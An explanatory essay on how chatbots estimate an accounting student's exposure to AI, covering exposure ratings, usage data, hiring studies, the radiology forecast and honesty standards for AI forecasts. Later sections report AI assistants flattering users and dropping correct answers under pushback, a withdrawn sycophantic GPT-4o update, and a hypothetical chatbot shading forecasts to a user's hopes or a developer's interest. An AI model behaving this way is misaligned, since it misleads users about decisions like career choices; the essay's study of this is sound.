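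Asking the same model again doesn't reveal these differences. Henseke and colleagues found that rerunning a model barely changed its ranking, but switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching to another company's model. A student who asks one chatbot five times may get five similar answers and wrongly conclude that the rating is reliable.

It is hard to say which model is right. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4's old ratings match measured AI use best, but people may not yet be using everything newer models can do. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes exposure scores as "conjecture". That is fair for most existing scores, but researchers could test them. For example, a rating of E1 means that a chatbot halves the time a task takes, so they could time accountants doing the task with and without one.

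Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that exposure ratings should rest on existing evidence and not only on a model's priors. This fits the earlier finding that measured results predict a model's abilities better than the model's own description of them.

Another improvement is to rate separately whether AI can do a task and whether a business would risk letting it. Gao and Huang (2026) did this for 923 occupations in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, using a group of language models as raters. They did so because they argue that existing ratings ignore liability, compliance and physical safety. For example, AI might draft a flawless audit opinion, but someone still has to answer for it in court if the company collapses.

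### Measuring what people use AI for

Researchers can avoid some of these judgments by looking at what people already do with AI. Anthropic (2026) combined O*NET tasks, records of Claude conversations and Eloundou and colleagues' ratings into a single measure. Fortune reported, based on this work, that AI could theoretically automate 94% of computer and mathematical tasks but was handling only about 33%. "Automate" is too strong, because the underlying ratings assess whether AI could make a task at least twice as fast. Still, the gap shows how much ratings of what AI could do can differ from what people use it for.

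Usage records have their own bias because chatbot users aren't a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared each occupational group's share of conversations with its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of employment but 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer app and 52% of its use by businesses through the API. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. Business and financial jobs, which include accounting, are also overrepresented, so raw usage probably overstates how exposed accounting is relative to most other work.

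An occupation's rating can change when nothing about the occupation has. If thousands of programmers start using Claude, accountants' share of conversations falls, even if accountants use it as much as before. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, which were 14 months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute much of this to changes in who was using Claude, partly because Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, during this period.

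They also compared data from Claude's consumer app with data from its business API. The two gave employment estimates with opposite signs, even though the company, the method of sorting conversations and the family of models were the same.

Yin and Ogut corrected for the mix of users by dividing each occupation's score by its ratio of conversations to employment. This moved statistical assistants down 340 places in Anthropic's combined measure and customer service representatives up 145. It also weakened the estimated links between exposure and employment by 42% to 93%.

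The correction has a drawback for someone choosing a career. Suppose an occupation has a share c of conversations and a share f of employment, and its score is simply c. The corrected score is

c / (c/f) = f,

which is just the size of the occupation and contains no information about AI. Anthropic's measure keeps some information because it also includes the task ratings. But after the correction, its top three occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large, so size may still affect the ranking. That could be useful to a government planning retraining for millions of people, but the student needs to know how exposed one accountant's work is, not how many accountants there are.

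Software that matches conversations to tasks adds another error. In one analysis, the software assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to editing documents, a task found in occupations that employ only 1.6% of workers. Many of those conversations could have come from students improving essays or people rewriting emails. Surveys of workers avoid this problem and include people who don't use AI, but they usually have too few respondents in each occupation. None of the usage measures Yin and Ogut examined had a correlation above 0.41 with workers' answers in one such survey.

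Usage records are also poor evidence of AI replacing accountants, though they are better evidence of AI helping them. A firm that fully automates its bookkeeping with AI no longer has a bookkeeper whose chatbot use could be recorded. Low use could therefore mean that AI can't do a job, that the employer has banned it, or that it has already taken over the work.

### Giving the rating a date

The student will start work in about 2030, but all these ratings concern tools that existed, or that raters could imagine, at the time of rating. Lund and colleagues call exposure scores "signals, not forecasts". The pattern of exposure has already changed once. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) reports that routine, lower-paid work had the highest risk on older measures of automation, while analytical and administrative jobs have the highest exposure on recent ones.

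Repeating the 2023 ratings every year wouldn't solve this. GPT-4 already gave accountants a ζ of 100%, so that score can't rise however much AI improves. It would be the same whether an AI system halved the time an accountant needs or did the whole job. Some of the labels are also out of date. Current chatbots can read a 60-page lease, so that task would now be E1.

A forward-looking rating needs a date and a stricter test. For each task, the student could ask: "What is the probability that by June 2030 an AI system on the market will complete this task to a professional standard, with no accountant involved?" If wᵢ is a task's weight and pᵢ is that probability, the expected share of the job's tasks, by weight, that AI can do alone is

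S = Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ.

Suppose three chatbots each answer this question for a full list of accounting tasks and for three dates, and give these values of S (all invented):

| | December 2026 | June 2030 | June 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Chatbot B | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Chatbot C | 40% | 65% | 80% |

If the student asked only chatbot C about several dates, they would learn that AI is likely to take on much more accounting work, but not that C's numbers are unusually high. If they asked all three chatbots only about today, they would find a 30-point disagreement but get no forecast. Asking all three about every date takes nine sets of answers and gives a range of 30% to 65% for 2030. That range reflects the uncertainty better than any single number, but it is too wide to be much help.

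Measuring what AI systems can do today can narrow the range of forecasts. Suppose researchers test current systems on the same tasks and find that they can do 15% of the work alone. Chatbot A's forecast rises from 10% today to 30% in 2030, so the odds grow by a factor of 3.9, from 1:9 to 3:7. Applying that growth to the measured 15% gives about 40% in 2030. Chatbot B's growth gives 30% and chatbot C's gives 33%. The range for 2030 shrinks from 35 points to about 10, because most of the disagreement was about the present. For 2034, the same method gives 50% to 66%.

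This works only if chatbots disagree more about what AI can do now than about how fast it will improve. They do in this example, but nobody seems to have tested whether real chatbots do. This also assumes that the odds would grow by the same factor from a lower starting point.

Another option is to average the ratings from several models. Henseke and colleagues found that averaging nine models raised the ratings' reliability, meaning their consistency, from 0.75 to 0.96, but an average keeps any error that all the models share. They recommend reporting every model's result along with the combined one. Yin similarly advises showing workers the range across different methods, stating the uncertainty, and not presenting a single number as definitive. She has said she wouldn't change her own job or her child's major because of one measure.

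A range across chatbots shows only how much they differ, so it isn't a 90% confidence interval. If all three underestimate how fast AI will improve, the true figure for 2030 could easily be above 40%.

The list of tasks will change too. O*NET has added, dropped and re-rated tasks in a dozen updates since 2023. By 2034, accountants may spend much of their time on work that isn't on today's list, such as investigating why two AI systems produced different accounts for the same company. A rating based on today's tasks leaves that work out, even if the student asks several chatbots.

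## Moving from an occupation's rating to jobs and pay

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the student that AI will be able to do half of an accountant's tasks by 2030. The number of accountants could still rise or fall, and openings for graduates could shrink even if the total barely changes. These changes depend on how fast firms adopt AI, what it costs them, what the law requires, which tasks remain for people, and how much more accounting work clients buy when the price falls.

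### Adoption, cost and law

AI can't change much at an accounting firm until the firm uses it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US establishments use AI, with shares above 60% in computing and publishing. These Census Bureau figures cover AI use in any part of a business, so an office that uses a chatbot to write emails counts the same as one that has automated its bookkeeping. Firms can also be slow to reorganize around a tool they already have. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work, told Fortune (2025) that turning better AI into changes at work is "time-consuming".

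AI also has to save the firm money after the cost of checking its work and fixing its mistakes. Suppose an accountant who costs $50 an hour takes an hour to prepare a tax return. If AI drafts the return for $5 and the accountant checks it in 40 minutes, the firm saves about $12. But if one return in ten contains an AI mistake that the accountant misses, and each mistake costs $200 to fix, mistakes add an average of $20 per return, and using AI loses the firm about $8 per return.

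The law can require a person even where AI is cheaper and better. If only a qualified auditor may sign an audit, the occupation will continue to exist. But one auditor may be able to sign for three times as many companies once AI does the underlying work, so a licensing rule doesn't guarantee as many jobs.

### When AI does half of the work

In this invented example, a hundred accountants each work 2,000 hours a year and together produce 10,000 sets of accounts, at 20 hours a set. They cost $50 an hour, so a set costs $1,000. AI then does half the work on each set for $100, which cuts the price to $600. The table shows what happens if clients respond strongly or weakly to the lower price.

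| | Before AI | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's hours per set | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Price per set | $1,000 | $600 | $600 |
| Sets sold per year | 10,000 | 27,778 | 12,910 |
| Accountants needed | 100 | 139 | 65 |

AI has the same abilities in both cases, but employment rises by 39% in one and falls by 35% in the other. Economists measure the clients' response by the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If h is the share of human hours that remains and p is the new price as a share of the old one, then

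new employment / old employment = h × p⁻ᵉ.

Here h is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The strong response has an elasticity of 2 and the weak one 0.5. Employment stays at 100 if the elasticity is about 1.36. If the firms keep all the savings as profit instead of cutting the price, sales stay the same and 50 accountants are enough.

An exposure score doesn't measure how much demand rises when prices fall, which can differ even between accounting services. A company that has to file accounts once a year won't file them twice because filing got cheaper, but it might ask for cheaper advice on its cash flow every month instead of every year.

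Pay can move in the opposite direction from employment. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) describes an argument by the economists Autor and Thompson that the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so pay may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment may rise while pay falls.

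Job openings for beginners can fall sharply even when total employment hardly changes. Suppose five of a firm's 100 accountants leave each year and are replaced by five graduates. If AI lets the firm manage with 97 accountants, the firm can hire two graduates and dismiss nobody. Employment falls by 3%, but openings for graduates fall by 60%. The firm would have to hire nobody for seven years to get from 100 accountants down to 65 without dismissals.

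### The radiology forecast

The best-known career advice based on a forecast of AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In 2016, on stage in Toronto, he advised people to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added "It might be ten years", according to Inside Story. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, a useful distinction because the two went wrong in different ways.

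Hinton's prediction was about ability, and it was at least partly right, since AI did learn to interpret scans and radiologists now use many such systems. Other tools write part of the report, and one company says its software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). But Hinton's ten years ended in 2026, and he told Big Technology that the change was happening "in a much slower time scale than I predicted" (*He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026). He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

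The advice to stop training radiologists was about jobs, and so far it has been badly wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology jobs will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

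Several of the links described above explain the difference. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and it is unclear who would be liable if AI missed a tumor. The population has also aged and more people have health insurance, so radiology would probably have grown even without AI.

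Hinton has corrected himself twice. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In the June 2026 interview with Big Technology, he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two main reasons. He hadn't expected cheaper scans to lead to so many more of them. He had also based his picture of the job on a former student who became a radiologist, only interpreted scans and "didn't particularly like people". Asked whether there would eventually be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know.

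AI hasn't yet taken over reading scans, so nobody knows what would happen to radiologists' jobs if it did. Radiology therefore doesn't prove that AI won't replace workers, though people often cite it as proof. The case does show that to give good advice, Hinton would have needed to know about insurance rules, patient demand and how radiologists spend their working day, which he couldn't learn from his expertise in AI.

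Ten years is also too short to judge the advice fully. A doctor who wrote about it in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke and in the second year of hospital training when Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024. Training in radiology takes five or six years, so a radiologist of the same age would qualify in about 2028 and might work into the 2060s, about as late as the accounting student will.

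Christoph Herpfer, an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, says people in the 1990s expected spreadsheets to eliminate accountants' jobs, but accountants moved into more complex advisory work. That is encouraging, but unlike spreadsheets, AI can also give advice.

Communications of the ACM's *Will AI Take Your Job?* reports that after chatbots arrived, demand on online freelance platforms fell by about 30% for writing and 20% for software work. Clients there often want one finished text or program, and don't need a license holder to approve it. Hinton expects demand for call center workers to fall too, because people won't complain about their bills more often when complaining gets easier. But he may be too early again. The payments company Klarna said AI had let it cut its staff by 40%, then admitted a year later that it had hired many people back.

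### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They classed 47% of US jobs as high-risk, meaning a probability above 70%. Like an exposure score, the 47% was an estimate of what computers could do, not a prediction of job losses.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the estimates with changes in employment and wages between 2019 and 2024. Employment did worse in high-risk and moderate-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, so the ranking may have had some value, but wages rose in all three groups. The pandemic could explain part of the difference in employment, because it hit some kinds of work much harder than others.

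Broady and colleagues also used a newer score based on what people do with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Occupations with high scores, which include writing, programming and customer service, grew in both employment and pay. Frey and Osborne had rated many of these as relatively safe because they thought creative and social skills would be hard to automate. They were wrong about what AI would be able to do, yet employment in these occupations still grew, at least until 2024.

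### Young workers in exposed occupations

An occupation's total employment can hide changes among its youngest workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such changes in records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers kept growing. Among health aides, whose work is much less exposed to AI, employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones.

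The August 2026 update of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's exposure ratings. From November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

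The same measure was 15% in July 2025. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and 16%, came from a different method, so a chatbot that reports a rise from 13% to 16% to 19% is mixing two measures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% overall. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising.

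One possible reason is that beginners rely more on textbooks and written procedures, which AI has also learned from, while experienced workers know things nobody has written down. A new accountant may know the rules for valuing stock, for example, but a senior one also knows which client tends to count the same boxes twice.

### Objections to the Stanford findings

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue that the decline began too early for AI to be the cause. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing makes it hard to blame AI for the whole decline.

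They also point out that any hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group the most. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

These arguments explain the start of the decline better than what came later. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. If hiring had frozen only in 2022, the effect would also have left the 22-to-25 group by 2026, because the people not hired that year would now be at least 26. But hiring has stayed weak across the economy, so the aging effect may still be adding to the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, the gap between the most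 and least exposed groups stayed at 18 percentage points.

Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes much more difference, cutting the gap from 18 points to 9. One possible explanation is that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt graduates' prospects. Another is that the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. It isn't possible to tell from the data which is right.

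Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in a national survey, at 2 points compared with 13 in the payroll data. The survey's 2-point gap could be due to chance. But the two sources nearly agree within professional, information and financial services, which are more relevant to the accounting student. The gap there was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey.

Another study suggests the opposite. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an analysis by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs of more than 21,000 US firms. The firms that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. These may be successful firms that would have grown anyway. They may also have taken business from competitors that then hired fewer people, in which case both studies could be right.

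Young people in office jobs exposed to AI seem to be having a harder time, but nobody knows how much of that is due to AI. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks it is probably a combination of causes. If the main cause is high interest rates, openings may well recover before the student graduates in 2030, but if it is AI, they will probably keep shrinking as AI improves.

### Layoffs and the wider job market

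Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg notes that the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which account for most of the change in the Stanford data. The count could also be too high in places, since a company may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor. Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

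AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. Much of this work ends when the buildings are finished, and it is little help to someone with an accounting degree.

The number of layoffs may not stay small. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman now thinks AI could displace one worker in 11, and finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to make layoffs from automation. Experienced workers who lose their jobs may also suffer more. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are the hardest hit, with job searches taking about five weeks longer.

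National figures for November 2026 show little firing and little hiring. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that US employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labor force. One economist Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong", saying that nearly everyone who wants a job has one, while another called it "shockingly weak".

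The student can't learn much about accounting from either reading. Kinder compares economy-wide data to an alarm that can detect a house fire but not a fire on the kitchen stove. Unemployment can be low even when there are very few openings for graduates, because people who already have jobs keep them.

### What to look up for one occupation

An adviser, human or chatbot, should first check how many beginners employers hired in the occupation each year, since total employment can hold steady while entry-level hiring collapses. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, with monthly updates. Hiring figures are better than job advertisements because AI has made it easier for employers to post jobs they don't seriously mean to fill.

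Next, the adviser should check the licensing rules where the student plans to work to find out which tasks legally require a qualified person, whether insurers or regulators insist on one, and how much work one person may sign off on. In accounting, these rules could make auditing a safer choice than bookkeeping even if AI becomes equally good at both.

To judge adoption, the adviser should look for figures on the occupation's industry and on firms of the size the student might join. It also matters whether those firms use AI to complete tasks or to help staff with them, since the losses among young workers were concentrated in occupations where AI completes tasks.

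The adviser should also check what period each figure covers. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year. A chatbot whose information ends in June would tell the student that AI layoffs are at a record high.

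## Telling the user honestly what is and is not known

If a chatbot tells the accounting student about May's record job cuts but not about October's low, its answer is true but gives the student the wrong idea. Whether the answer is honest depends on whether honesty requires more than saying true things.

### What honesty could require

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call an AI system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. For every statement S,

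honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

truthful: states(S) ⇒ S is true.

A chatbot that learned from a 2024 article that AI can't prepare tax returns could honestly repeat that claim and be wrong. Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness than one of honesty, partly because it is hard to establish what an AI system believes. Requiring only honesty also leaves a loophole. If a university rewards its chatbot for encouraging enrollment and penalizes it for insincerity, the chatbot can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that every degree pays off.

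Since no system is always right, Evans and colleagues propose a ban on "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. Negligence depends on the information available to the system. A chatbot that can search the web but repeats the 2024 claim without checking is more negligent than one that can't search.

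Forecasts don't fit this standard neatly. "Junior accounting jobs will shrink by 2032" will turn out true or false, but neither outcome can make "there is a 60% chance that they will shrink" false. Philosophers disagree about what a speaker asserts by giving a probability. On one view, the speaker reports their own confidence, so a chatbot that is 60% confident speaks truly even if it did no research. On another, the speaker makes a claim about what the evidence supports, and can be sincere but mistaken. The student needs the second kind of claim because they are asking about accounting, not about the chatbot's confidence.

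In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson offers a strict rule that applies to unhedged predictions, which is that people should assert only what they know. "Accounting is a safe career" breaks this rule even if accounting turns out to be safe, because nobody knows that yet. A looser rule lets people assert whatever they have good reason to believe, which would allow "AI will be better at bookkeeping in 2030 than it is now". But Evans and colleagues note that a statement that is more likely true than false can still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves.

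A chatbot could obey all these rules by saying nothing, so Evans and colleagues also describe a broader ideal, in which an AI system is informative, well calibrated, open about the limits of its knowledge, and careful not to mislead people with true statements. To meet both standards when answering the student's question, a chatbot should say only what the evidence supports, give probabilities that match it, volunteer what the student would want to know, and avoid creating a false impression through emphasis or omission.

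The last demand, honesty about what is and is not known, is the easiest to break without noticing, because true statements can still mislead. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate is bad at philosophy, although the letter doesn't say so. Similarly, a chatbot citing the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues could make accounting sound safe by quoting only the growth in total employment, or doomed by quoting only the fall among the youngest workers.

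### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a document it calls a constitution, and released the current version on January 21, 2026, the day Axios published *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*. In its announcement, Anthropic says it wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty, to be frank but caring, and to trust users to judge their own interests. It also lists balancing honesty with compassion as a difficult trade-off. Frankness seems to rule out hiding a bad forecast from the student, but it doesn't settle how prominently Claude should present the forecast.

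OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that these include honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In August, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A chatbot has to be clear about both its capabilities and its limits when it forecasts its own successors.

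These rules don't all carry the same weight. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were user-level rules, while "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). A user has to be explicit to override a user-level rule, but context alone can override a guideline (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under the 2025 ranking, if a student typed "just yes or no, please", the model could have answered only "yes" without breaking any firm rule.

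*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page code, still in draft, that is mainly about keeping humans in control of advanced AI. Microsoft intends it to guide models developed in 2027 and later, so the student can learn little from it about the chatbots available now.

These documents all describe what the companies want their models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do. OpenAI presents the Spec as a target in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and Anthropic asks readers to keep the "gap between intention and reality in mind". The student can use the published standards to decide what to complain about, but only tests can show how often a chatbot meets them.

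### A number or a refusal

A chatbot could reasonably refuse to predict AI progress. Chatbots have no track record on forecasts that take years to resolve, and they made large errors in the tests of whether they could foresee later advances in AI. A percentage can look calculated when the model has only produced a plausible figure. A user might also remember "70%" for years after forgetting the reasons and the date.

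But the student has to choose a course anyway. If the chatbot refuses to answer, they will rely on a worried relative or their own hopes, and neither has a better record. OpenAI (2025) took a similar view of financial advice in an earlier version of the Spec, since replaced. When a user asked whether to buy a company's stock, declining and adding general remarks about goals and risk tolerance counted as a violation. The approved reply also declined to give direct advice, but it added that most people do better with broad index funds and offered to set out the case for and against the stock. In a medical example, a flat diagnosis of dizziness was also a violation, while a likely explanation with advice on when to see a doctor was acceptable.

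The Spec's examples of such advice are legal, medical and financial, and don't include careers. But a degree can cost more than most people ever put into one stock, so similar care seems reasonable. It is probably better for a chatbot to give a number where it has evidence, such as a trend or a hiring record, and to decline where it doesn't. For example, it can estimate the chance that accounting firms will hire fewer graduates in 2030 than in 2025, but it has almost no evidence about the student's salary in 2045 and should say so.

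### Exact figures, ranges and changing answers

Once a chatbot gives a number, it has to decide how exact to be. If the evidence supports a probability q and the chatbot states p, its expected Brier score (lower is better) is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the second term depends on what the chatbot says. Rounding a correct 62% to 60% makes that term 0.02² = 0.0004, while being wrong by 20 points makes it 0.04, a hundred times as much. The extra digit in "62%" adds almost no accuracy, and it suggests a precision that no chatbot has on this subject.

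Giving a range is more honest about uncertainty than giving a single figure, but the range's meaning can be unclear. If a chatbot says "AI will be able to do 30% to 65% of an accountant's tasks by 2030", people can later check whether such ranges contain the true figure as often as it claimed. "The chance of fewer junior jobs is 45% to 75%" is harder to interpret, because the number of jobs will either fall or not, leaving no true percentage to compare with the range. The range could mean that different methods gave different answers, or that an afternoon's research might move the estimate that far. Ranges can also be too wide to be useful, and a chatbot that always answers "5% to 95%" is avoiding the question. A good compromise is to give one rounded figure and explain how far it could move and why.

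Sometimes the chatbot's estimate changes because the user rephrased the question. Suppose the student asks whether there will be fewer junior accounting jobs in 2032 than today, and the chatbot says 65%. In a new conversation, they ask whether there will be at least as many, and it says 50%. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. It is hard to say which one the chatbot believes, or whether it has a belief at all, so neither answer clearly meets the strict definition of honesty.

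An unsteady estimate can still contain information, so banning such numbers would be too harsh. People's estimates also change with the wording. The second answer implies a 50% chance of fewer jobs, so averaging it with the first gives 57.5%, which may be more accurate than either because a tendency to say yes pushes the two in opposite directions. But the student normally sees only one answer and doesn't know that different wording could have produced another. A chatbot should therefore state a probability like this only if it, or the software around it, has asked the question several ways and reports the spread. Otherwise, it should at least warn that the figure is rough.

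Not every change is a fault. "Will AI replace accountants?" and "Will firms hire fewer trainees?" are different questions and should get different answers.

### Experts who disagree

Suppose an AI researcher puts the chance of fewer junior accounting jobs at 80%, and a labor economist puts it at 30%. Averaging the two is modest and often fairly accurate, but if the chatbot only says 55%, the student won't learn that the experts disagreed, or about what. They may agree that AI will be able to do the work and disagree only about whether cheaper accounts will bring in more clients. If so, the chatbot should tell the student, because the economist's opinion on demand deserves more weight than the researcher's. Hinton's forecast for radiologists failed largely because he applied his knowledge of AI to questions about patients and insurers.

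Presenting both experts without comment makes the chatbot less likely to be wrong, but it can mislead the student by treating them as equals even if one has a good forecasting record and the other sells accounting software. Endorsing one expert risks giving that expert too much weight, especially on AI, where experienced forecasters have repeatedly been too cautious. Evans and colleagues also worry that strict rules about truth could force AI systems to conform to accepted opinion, and want them to be free to propose alternative views. A chatbot can reasonably depart from the experts if it makes clear that the estimate is its own and explains which step in their reasoning it disagrees with.

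### How much bad news to volunteer

The student might ask which accounting firms have the best training programs without asking about AI. A chatbot could answer that question in full and not mention that those firms may be taking fewer trainees by the time the student applies.

Most people would want to hear about this while they can still change course. The current Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, supports raising it. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", such as later regret over sending an angry email. The model can point this out but shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people who are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

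A chatbot also has good reasons not to volunteer the forecast. The forecast is weak, and the student didn't ask for it. If the chatbot adds a paragraph about AI to every answer about accounting, the student will learn to skip it. A chatbot also reaches far more students than a human adviser does. If it discouraged a hundred thousand of them from entering the profession, firms could run short of trainees. The few who ignored the warning would then find jobs easily, and the warning would have helped make the forecast wrong.

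A sensible rule is to mention the risk once, briefly, if it is large and the decision is still open, and then answer the question. This rule favors telling a first-year student, but it is less clear whether to tell a graduate who starts at a firm on Monday. The chatbot also has to examine the alternatives as closely as it examined accounting. If it lists the risks of accounting and then suggests nursing without mentioning the shifts or the pay, it has misled the student even if its forecast for accounting was good.

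### The developer's interest and the user's

Companies that sell AI gain when people believe it is powerful, because employers buy it, investors fund it, and workers who fear falling behind subscribe. A chatbot's developer therefore has a reason to welcome answers that exaggerate what AI can do. Developers also have reasons to understate it, since frightened voters may demand regulation. No published evidence shows that developers train models to promote AI in career advice. Models are known to favor AI when recommending fields, but this bias could come from enthusiastic training text.

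Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. The definition doesn't require intent. If a company trained its model to say whatever kept people subscribing, and confident predictions about AI worked best, the model could end up lying in this sense without anyone at the company planning it.

Users can make it harder for an assistant to be honest, because someone who has paid for a year of an accounting degree would like to hear that it was a good idea. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants. They gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user asked if they were sure. People rating the answers sometimes preferred a well-written flattering reply to a correct one. Developers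 use such ratings in training, which helps explain the assistants' behavior.

Rules alone don't prevent flattery. OpenAI's February 2025 list of rules already included "Don't be sycophantic", but in April 2025 the company had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. We don't know how much flattery would affect an answer to the student's question today, because models have changed a lot since then and Sharma and colleagues tested facts and feedback rather than career forecasts.

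One answer can satisfy both pressures, so they don't cancel out. An example is "AI will transform accounting, and people like you who learn to use it will thrive," which makes AI sound powerful, comforts the student and encourages them to keep using the chatbot. It may be true, but the student should ask for more evidence for it than for an answer that satisfies neither pressure.

To check for flattery, the student can ask for the same probability in three new conversations. They say in the first that they love accounting and hope to stay, and in the second that they hate it and want an excuse to leave. In the third, they don't mention their feelings. If the chatbot puts the chance of fewer junior jobs at 35%, 65% and 50%, it is adjusting its forecast to the student's wishes, which have no effect on the job market. The developer's bias is harder to detect this way because it would affect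 all three answers equally. Comparing chatbots from several companies doesn't help much either, since those companies all sell AI.

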